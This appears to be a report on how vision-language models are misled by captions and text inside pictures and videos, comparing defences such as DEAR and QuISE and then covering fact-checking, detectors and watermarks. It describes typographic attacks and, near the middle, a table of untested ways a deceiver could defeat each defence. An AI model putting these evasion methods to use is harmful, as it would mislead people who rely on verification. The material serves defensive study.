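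In one video, a green plastic box stops a carton from closing, but the misleading title identifies the obstacle as a container with a blue lid. Qwen3.5-Plus chose the container when asked directly, even though its reasoning noted that the green box was on top. With DEAR, the selector hid the title and the reader chose the green box.

Zhu and colleagues compared DEAR with simpler methods on 500 videos. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer that the misleading title supported, as a percentage of all answers.

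| Method | Qwen3.5-Plus | Seed 2.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 47.6 | 50.8 | 34.4 |
| DEAR's reader prompt, nothing hidden | 43.2 | 47.4 | 30.6 |
| Model reviews its own answer | 42.0 | 46.8 | 26.8 |
| DEAR | 11.6 | 15.0 | 12.8 |

Accuracy on videos with misleading titles rose from 47.2–64.0% to 81.8–85.2%, still 5 to 12 points below DEAR's accuracy on the same videos without a title.

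DEAR did not lower accuracy when there was no misleading title to correct. With no title, accuracy was 1.0 to 3.4 points higher than with the ordinary prompt. With an accurate title, it was unchanged for Seed and slightly higher for the other two models. An accurate title seldom contradicts the footage, so there is usually no reason for the selector to hide it.

Two ablations, versions of DEAR with one part removed, used Qwen3.5-Plus. Giving the reader the conflict report lowered accuracy with misleading titles from 85.2% to 76.4%, perhaps because the report repeats the false claim that the selector has hidden. Leaving the title visible lowered accuracy to 52.4%. This second result is less informative than it looks because the reader received neither the masked video nor the report, which is almost the same as using the reader prompt alone (53.6%). A better test of whether hiding text is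 necessary would give the reader the report and the original video.

### Replacing the words in a picture

Hiding all the text in a picture also removes street signs and watermarks. Lu and colleagues designed QuISE, a more complex method, to limit this loss. The model first picks out text that might influence its answer. Software then makes two copies of the picture and replaces that text with a different irrelevant word in each. If the model gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it returns the model's answer for the original picture.

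Suppose a note reading "taxi" sits beside a clock. The model should answer "clock" for both edited copies, so QuISE discards the original answer, "taxi". If the question is what a street sign says, the edited copies should produce two different answers, so QuISE keeps the original answer.

The table shows percentage accuracy on 8,558 attacked pictures. The comparison prompt is an instruction to look for suspicious text or logos before answering.

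| Model | No defence | Inspection prompt | QuISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8 | 52.0 | 78.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8 | 46.2 | 73.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2 | 45.2 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 71.9 | 85.8 |

QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors that the attacks caused, and made wrong about 1% of the answers that were right despite the attack. The inspection prompt corrected 19% to 29% of the errors and made 2% to 13% of the right answers wrong. On the self-generated attacks, the inspection prompt lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 54.8% to 50.8%, while QuISE raised it to 76.7%.

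QuISE didn't turn any of the three open models' right answers wrong on 3,002 clean pictures whose questions didn't involve reading. It did worse when the answer depended on genuine text, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept about 80% of its usual score. The model kept only 40% with one edited copy instead of two, so most of the protection for genuine text came from requiring the two answers to agree. Deleting the selected text defended against attacks about as well as QuISE did, but models kept 37 to 42 points less of their usual reading score.

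The extra safety takes more work, because the model has to read the text, choose what to replace, check that the replacement words are irrelevant and answer the question for three pictures.

### Changing the model itself

Several older defences work inside CLIP, the encoder that typographic attacks first fooled. Defense-Prefix adds a learned token before each candidate label. *Dyslexify* (2025) finds and suppresses the parts of CLIP that make it sensitive to written words, without retraining the model. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Defense-Prefix corrected 39% of the errors caused by attacks, and *Dyslexify* 58%. These figures aren't directly comparable with QuISE's, because these defences protected CLIP models and QuISE protected conversational ones.

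*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* extends this approach to conversational models. To find attention heads that mainly process written words, the method takes random directions in each head's output and scores every patch of a picture by

*A* × (*V* − *F*)

where *A* is the attention the head gives the patch, *V* is how strongly the patch points in the chosen direction, and *F* is the head's total output in that direction. A large score means that giving the patch more attention would push the output further in that direction. If the large scores fall mainly on patches where the researchers have inserted text, the head is probably one that reads.

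In conversational models, the method then sets the output of those heads to zero. The paper reports substantially higher accuracy on attacked pictures. But a verifier may need the same heads to read a street sign or an image generator's watermark.

Training can instead teach a model when to disregard text. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 1,000 examples, split equally among text-only questions, ordinary questions about images, and image questions with matching, corrupted or irrelevant text. The table gives percentage accuracy on photographs before and after fine-tuning.

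| Added text | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 → 77.5 | 85.5 → 84.2 |
| Matching | 92.3 → 87.6 | 92.8 → 87.0 |
| Corrupted | 28.7 → 71.3 | 50.8 → 82.7 |
| Irrelevant | 79.4 → 77.3 | 83.7 → 84.0 |

The gain with corrupted text is very large for so little training. The main drawback was that true text became less useful, adding 7.3 points to Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy before fine-tuning but only 2.8 afterwards. Deng and colleagues also found that leaving out the text-only examples could make a model reject text indiscriminately.

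The training carried over to some other tasks. Averaged over the three kinds of added text, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 80.8% to 89.0% on documents and from 81.9% to 88.8% on identifying a website's brand. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 72.3% on websites but hardly improved on mathematics.

Cui and colleagues, who built the VisualTextTrap benchmark, found ordinary fine-tuning much less effective. On LLaVA-Video videos with contradictory text, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy only from 27.8% to 31.0%. One possible reason is that Deng and colleagues put the text in the prompt, separate from the image. On-screen words reach the model in the same visual tokens as the scene, so it may be harder to train the model to separate the two.

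Their own method separates the two explicitly. One encoder specialises in text and another in the scene, and the model receives both outputs and the difference between them. Halfway through the network, four added modules, called experts, handle conflicts about timing, actions, objects and positions. A classifier helps choose the expert, and its influence depends on

(1 − *c*) / 2

where *c* measures how similar the text and scene vectors are. When they point the same way, *c* is 1 and the classifier has no influence. When they point in opposite directions, *c* is −1 and it has full influence.

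With more than 7,000 training examples, this method raised accuracy on LLaVA-Video to 77.1% when the added text contradicted the video. But the training examples also came from LLaVA-Video, and accuracy was lower elsewhere. It rose from 28.4% to 42.6% on VideoMME and from 12.1% to 52.7% on TemporalBench. Cui and colleagues report that the method preserved accuracy on videos without added text and improved it on videos with matching text.

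Liao and Cao narrowed the gap in ratings between mastheads by steering the model, which means adjusting its internal vectors while it runs. The steered model kept 75% of its sensitivity to an article's sourcing. The direction they used also lowered the ratings of reputable outlets not used to find it, such as NPR and Al Jazeera, though less strongly.

Steering is hard to recommend for verification. Liao and Cao applied it only to articles under reputable mastheads, so someone must first decide which outlets are reputable. It also lowers the model's trust in those outlets' genuine reports along with the forgeries. Their one-sentence instruction had a larger effect and didn't require access to the model's internals. Steering's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

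### When the picture can't refute the text

None of these studies tests whether a model can tell a photograph from a generated image, or a true place or date from a false one. Their questions are mostly about objects, actions and other things visible in the picture. Deng and colleagues' website test comes closest to verification, since real phishing sites can put another company's name in their code. Chiu and colleagues tested authenticity, but on medical images. In their tests, comparing verdicts with and without the source label worked far better than telling the model to ignore the label, which is consistent with the results for DEAR.

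The Glasgow video shows why success on visible facts may not carry over to facts the footage doesn't show, such as the city. With S2VA, the first call would describe firefighters at a burning building and might note that the city can't be identified. The second prompt would then let the model rely on the caption, which gives the city as Tel Aviv. If "Tel Aviv" were on the screen, DEAR's checker might find nothing in the footage to contradict it, and the reader would see the on-screen title unchanged. The experts in Cui and colleagues' method also depend on a mismatch between text and scene.

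Without the title, the model would be right to say it couldn't identify the city in this video. But QuISE treats refusals as invalid, so it could return to the original answer, Tel Aviv.

QuISE's safeguard for genuine text could fail on authenticity questions. If the only possible answers are "real" and "fake", two edited copies will often get the same answer by chance. A convincing Sora video with its watermark replaced might get "real" both times, and QuISE would then discard the watermark, the best evidence that the video was generated.

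These studies also don't test a deceiver who knows which defence is in use. Zhu and colleagues say they did not study text added as an attack. The self-generated attacks in Lu and colleagues' tests are tailored to each picture, but they were written without QuISE in mind. The table lists some untested ways around the defences.

| Defence | What a deceiver could try |
|---|---|
| S2VA | Draw the caption on the picture, so that the first call includes it |
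| DEAR | Add a second false title that makes a genuine street sign seem to be the mistake |
| QuISE | Use a logo without a name, or lettering that the software fails to find |
| Fine-tuning | Use a kind of false text that was missing from the training examples |
| Steering against mastheads | Leave out the branding and write a more persuasive caption |

A realistic test would let the attacker see how the defence works and revise the text until the defence fails. It would also include true captions and genuine watermarks, so a defence couldn't score well by discarding all text.

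## Checking against evidence from outside the post

Even a model that isn't influenced by the caption can't name a city if nothing in the footage identifies it. Fact-checkers get the place and date from evidence outside the post.

### What can settle place and date

An earlier copy is the quickest way to refute a claimed date. In October 2026, people shared a video of street vendors as proof that looters in France were selling stolen goods. Full Fact's *Video shows street vendors in Spain* (2026) reports that the clip had been online since at least 29 September, before the looting. That date is enough to refute the claim, even without knowing that the street was Gran Vía in Madrid. But an earlier copy gives only the latest possible filming date, and this video could have been filmed years before.

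Geolocation means matching buildings, signs or terrain in the picture with maps, satellite images or street-level photographs. It can identify the place precisely but is often little help in dating the picture, because streets change slowly.

Shadows can narrow down when an image was taken. BBC journalists use tools that calculate the sun's position, according to GoTranscript's *BBC Explains How It Verifies Viral News Videos (Full Transcript)*. A pole of height *h* casts a shadow of length *h* / tan(*a*), where *a* is the sun's angle above the horizon. At midday on 8 March, a two-metre pole casts a shadow of about 1.5 metres in Tel Aviv and 3.6 metres in Glasgow. Shadows don't reveal the year, because the sun returns to nearly the same position every 8 March, and they are no use for a fire at night. Weather records can sometimes help identify the year.

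Other footage of the event can support or undermine a claim. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checker, had clips of a fire from two angles and matched both to a market in St Petersburg. Elmas (2026), in *Unrelated clips misrepresented as Middle East war scenes*, rejected a video that supposedly showed the sinking of an Iranian frigate. The torpedo in the video hits the front of the ship, but in authentic footage it hits towards the rear.

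Publishers' records can settle where and when a photograph was taken when similar-looking pictures cause confusion. Grok wrongly said that Abdel Kareem Hana's photograph of a girl in Gaza was taken in Iraq in 2014, and cited Reuters. In *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, Dirga (2025) checked the Reuters pictures from 2014 and found girls who looked somewhat similar, but no match. The photo library of the Australian news agency AAP held a sequence that Hana took on 26 July 2025, including another frame of the same girl. A false date is much harder to maintain across a whole sequence in an agency's archive than in a single caption.

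### One video from start to finish

In March 2026, a Sydney-based Instagram account called NewsToTrust posted a clip of vehicles burning in a car park. The caption said it appeared to show the aftermath of missile impacts near Tel Aviv, and text across the picture read "Israel 14th March". Elmas checked it for AAP in roughly these steps:

1. **Extract frames.** He took stills from the video, since an image search needs a picture.
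2. **Search for the frames.** Google Images connected them with a plane crash in Philadelphia in January 2025. A YouTube compilation about the crash included part of the clip.
3. **Look up the event.** NBC had reported that the plane crashed near the Roosevelt Mall, where there is a Dunkin' Donuts. The chain's logo is visible on a door 30 seconds into the clip.
4. **Match the landmarks.** A red building appears four seconds into the clip. On Google Maps, the same building stands opposite the Philadelphia Dunkin' Donuts, whose entrance doors also match those in the clip.
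5. **Test the claimed place.** The Israeli newspaper Haaretz had reported that the chain hasn't operated in Israel since 2001.

The search result was only a lead, because whoever made the compilation could have mislabelled the clip too. The building and doors are better evidence, since they don't depend on anyone's caption. They establish where the clip was filmed but not when. The date comes from connecting the burning cars with the reported crash.

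The title overlaid on the clip gave the wrong country and date, but the logo on the door helped to identify the place.

### When ten matches are one source

People had already shared footage from the Philadelphia crash site as if it showed other places. Alt News reports that one video circulated as footage of Pakistan in May 2025, when the Bengali news channel ABP Ananda also aired it, and as footage of Tel Aviv or Tehran that June. In March 2026, an X account called it "confirmed" footage from Tel Aviv, and users reshared the post over 4,700 times.

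The strength of repeated captions as evidence depends on whether posters judged the clip independently or copied the caption. Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 against a clip being from Tel Aviv, before counting ten posts captioned "Tel Aviv". Someone who judged the clip independently would write "Tel Aviv" 80% of the time if it were from there and 40% of the time if it weren't, so one such post doubles the odds of Tel Aviv. In the middle row of the table, each of the nine later posters has a 10% chance of judging independently and otherwise copies the caption.

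| How the ten posts arose | Odds of Tel Aviv multiplied by | Chance that it is Tel Aviv |
|---|---|---|
| All ten posters judged independently | 1,024 | 98% |
| Nine later posters mostly copied | 2.9 | 13% |
| Nine later posters always copied | 2 | 9% |

The middle figure is the chance that a later post agrees if the caption is true (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 = 0.98) divided by the chance that it agrees if the caption is false (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 = 0.94). Nine later posts multiply the odds by (0.98/0.94)⁹, or about 1.5, in addition to the first post's factor of 2. Even 1.5 is probably too high, because people who check a clip and find the caption false may not repost it, so a search finds mostly the posts that agree.

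An older copy of a photo or video is useful partly because its caption can't have been copied from a later one. Footage said to show the home of Netanyahu's brother on fire had appeared in an earlier Facebook post, which placed the fire in New Jersey. That post predates the war, so it can't have been written to mislead people about the war. Full Fact's *Footage of US fire falsely claimed to show Netanyahu home* adds that the same account had posted the fire from other angles and that local news had reported it. The Israeli military also denied the story. It is an interested party, but the other evidence doesn't depend on its denial.

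Even an unreliable page can lead to good evidence. Full Fact's *Ukraine and beyond* advises people to read the comments under a video, since one may link to something they can check, but not to trust the comments themselves.

### What pixel detectors add

A pixel-level detector looks for traces of generation or editing and ignores the story that accompanies the image. Such detectors did badly on WildAIGC-Bench, the collection of fakes that had circulated online. The table gives Yu and colleagues' averages for each type of system. The last two columns, calculated from those averages, show how much a verdict should multiply the odds that it is correct.

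| Type of system | Fakes caught (%) | Genuine photographs called fake (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Value of "fake" | Value of "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 27.62 | 11.60 | 58.01 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Vision-language models trained for forensics | 38.67 | 17.79 | 60.44 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| General-purpose models | 51.85 | 5.56 | 73.14 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

A "real" verdict from an average visual detector is very weak evidence that a picture is genuine. If the picture was equally likely to be genuine or fake beforehand, the verdict raises the chance that it is genuine only from 50% to 55%. A "fake" verdict can be much stronger evidence, depending on the detector. PE-518 called only 1.72% of the genuine photographs fake, so its "fake" verdicts deserve attention, but it detected fewer than a quarter of the fakes.

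PE-518 had averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight other test collections, compared with 60.55% here. All ten visual detectors scored lower here than their averages on those collections. A high score on an older benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will do on news pictures.

The general-purpose models can use knowledge of events as well as the pixels, and some of the fakes had circulated widely enough that they may have been in the models' training data. The models' lead therefore doesn't show that they are better at analyzing pixels.

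Asking several systems doesn't solve the problem, because they often miss the same fakes. For 37% of the fakes, at least 18 of the 24 systems accepted the image. Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. No system both accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

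A better detector wouldn't settle the context question, and its output can make a claim-checking system worse. In *Fact or Fake?*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues built a system in which a language model searches the web and examines the picture. Two more models then argue for and against the claim, and another gives the verdict. A second version also received a detector's verdict and confidence as evidence.

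The researchers report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a system's alarms that are right with the share of false items it catches. Adding the detector lowered F1 from 0.81 to 0.74 on MMFakeBench and from 0.55 to 0.51 on DGM4, a collection with many altered faces. The MMFakeBench result is more informative, because the system was right only 55% of the time on DGM4 without the detector.

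Most false items in MMFakeBench are false because of their text or because the text and picture don't match. A detector that labels a genuine photograph "real" is correct, but the system can wrongly treat that label as support for the caption. When Sagar and colleagues tested five detectors alone, the scoring counted a correct "real" label on a miscaptioned photograph as an error. This is an unfair test of forgery detection, but a reasonable test of whether a detector can evaluate claims.

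Detector errors also caused the system to miss forgeries. In one example, someone had swapped a face in a photograph, and the detector classified the image as real with high confidence. The system stopped examining the picture early, both debating models cited the detector's result, and the final verdict was "real".

Sagar and colleagues conclude that detector output should be optional evidence and never decisive. They didn't test letting the detector affect only the authenticity verdict, which might avoid much of the harm.

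### Signed records and invisible watermarks

A checker can look for information that a camera or image generator added when it made the file. Content Credentials are records of a file's origin and edits that follow a standard from the industry group C2PA. The company that makes the camera or software signs the record cryptographically, so the check fails if someone changes the file without updating the record. Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark in the picture itself.

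| | Signed record | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What a valid result shows | Which company signed the record, and what it says about the file's origin and edits | A participating company's AI made or edited at least part of the picture |
| What it doesn't show | Whether the caption is true | Whether the depicted event happened |
| After a screenshot | Usually lost | Usually still detectable |
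| What its absence shows | Almost nothing | Little, unless the checker knows which generator to suspect |

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses both signed records and watermarks. Uploading, resizing or taking a screenshot can remove a signed record, while a watermark carries less information but is more likely to survive. A signed record from a camera would be strong evidence that the Glasgow fire footage was genuine. If the record included a trustworthy time and place, it could also refute the caption, but that information would probably be gone once someone had reposted the clip.

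Companies put these checks into many products in 2026. In May, Google extended them across Search, Gemini and Chrome (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). According to 9to5Google, people can ask Google Lens, AI Mode or Circle to Search whether a photo was made with AI. OpenAI opened its own checking tool the same month, and in July it added support for audio and gave developers access.

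On 7 October, Google launched a separate public detector for content from its own AI and its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It covers four companies, but a clean scan can't prove that a person made the file (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

OpenAI and Google explain a negative result differently. OpenAI draws no conclusion when its tool finds nothing. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* tells Gemini users that a missing SynthID mark means Google's AI did not make or edit the picture. This claim is too strong, because the same page says that repeated alterations can make the mark undetectable. EBU Spotlight also warns of tools that claim to remove it.

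There is little public evidence on how well this works. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital spread through screenshots in summer 2026, and that the watermark survived and showed the picture was fake. A detection rate can't be estimated from this one success.

Indicator, an outlet that covers online deception, ran a larger test of whether platforms label AI content. It published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only 169. Google and Meta often failed to label pictures from their own generators. The test shows that users can't treat a missing label as a sign that a post is genuine, though it didn't measure the accuracy of SynthID.

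AI labels can also be wrong. Another NewsToTrust clip showed people running across a hillside, with a title that placed them in Israel on 10 March 2026. Elmas traced it to Nepal in 2025, where people were gathering a valuable fungus. A copy on TikTok carried a creator's label marking it as AI-generated, but AFP found the footage authentic after the person who first posted it vouched for it and shared the location. A creator's label is an unverified claim, like a caption, whereas a valid signature at least identifies who made the claim.

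### Two verdicts, each with its evidence

Thai PBS's *Hong Kong fire video distorted as incident in Tel Aviv* describes a clip that AI-detection software classified as authentic. Street View images placed it at Wang Fuk Court in Hong Kong. Both findings belong in the answer, since reporting only the software's result would have made the Tel Aviv caption more convincing.

A sensible output gives separate verdicts on authenticity and context, with the evidence for each. The table compares Elmas's Philadelphia clip with the Glasgow clip as it might have appeared in the first few minutes to a checker who had found no other copy of it and recognised no landmark.

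| Question | Philadelphia clip | Glasgow clip |
|---|---|---|
| Did a camera record it? | Supported: it appears in a compilation about the crash and shows a real building and shop entrance | Not established: no signed record, and a detector's "real" adds little |
| Where? | Philadelphia: the red building and the doors match | Not established |
| When? | January 2025: NBC reported the crash | Not established |
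| Is the caption true? | No: it gives the wrong place and cause | Not established |

One solid contradiction is enough to reject a caption, but confirming a caption requires support for every part of it. A checker who has verified the place but not the date should say so rather than call the whole caption true.

"Not established" also shouldn't mean "probably false". First Draft's *Verification Guide booklet video* (2015) grades what a journalist knows about a picture's source and location. The grades for location include one for having no location data or visual clues, and another for having matched the picture with others from the scene but having no satellite or street-level images to confirm the location. Both would count as "not established", but the second leaves much less doubt. A guide from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, says some videos may be nearly impossible to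 verify without the original file.

A chatbot could also use "not established" to avoid searching. It should therefore list what it searched for and what it found, so that a reader can tell an unsuccessful search from no search.
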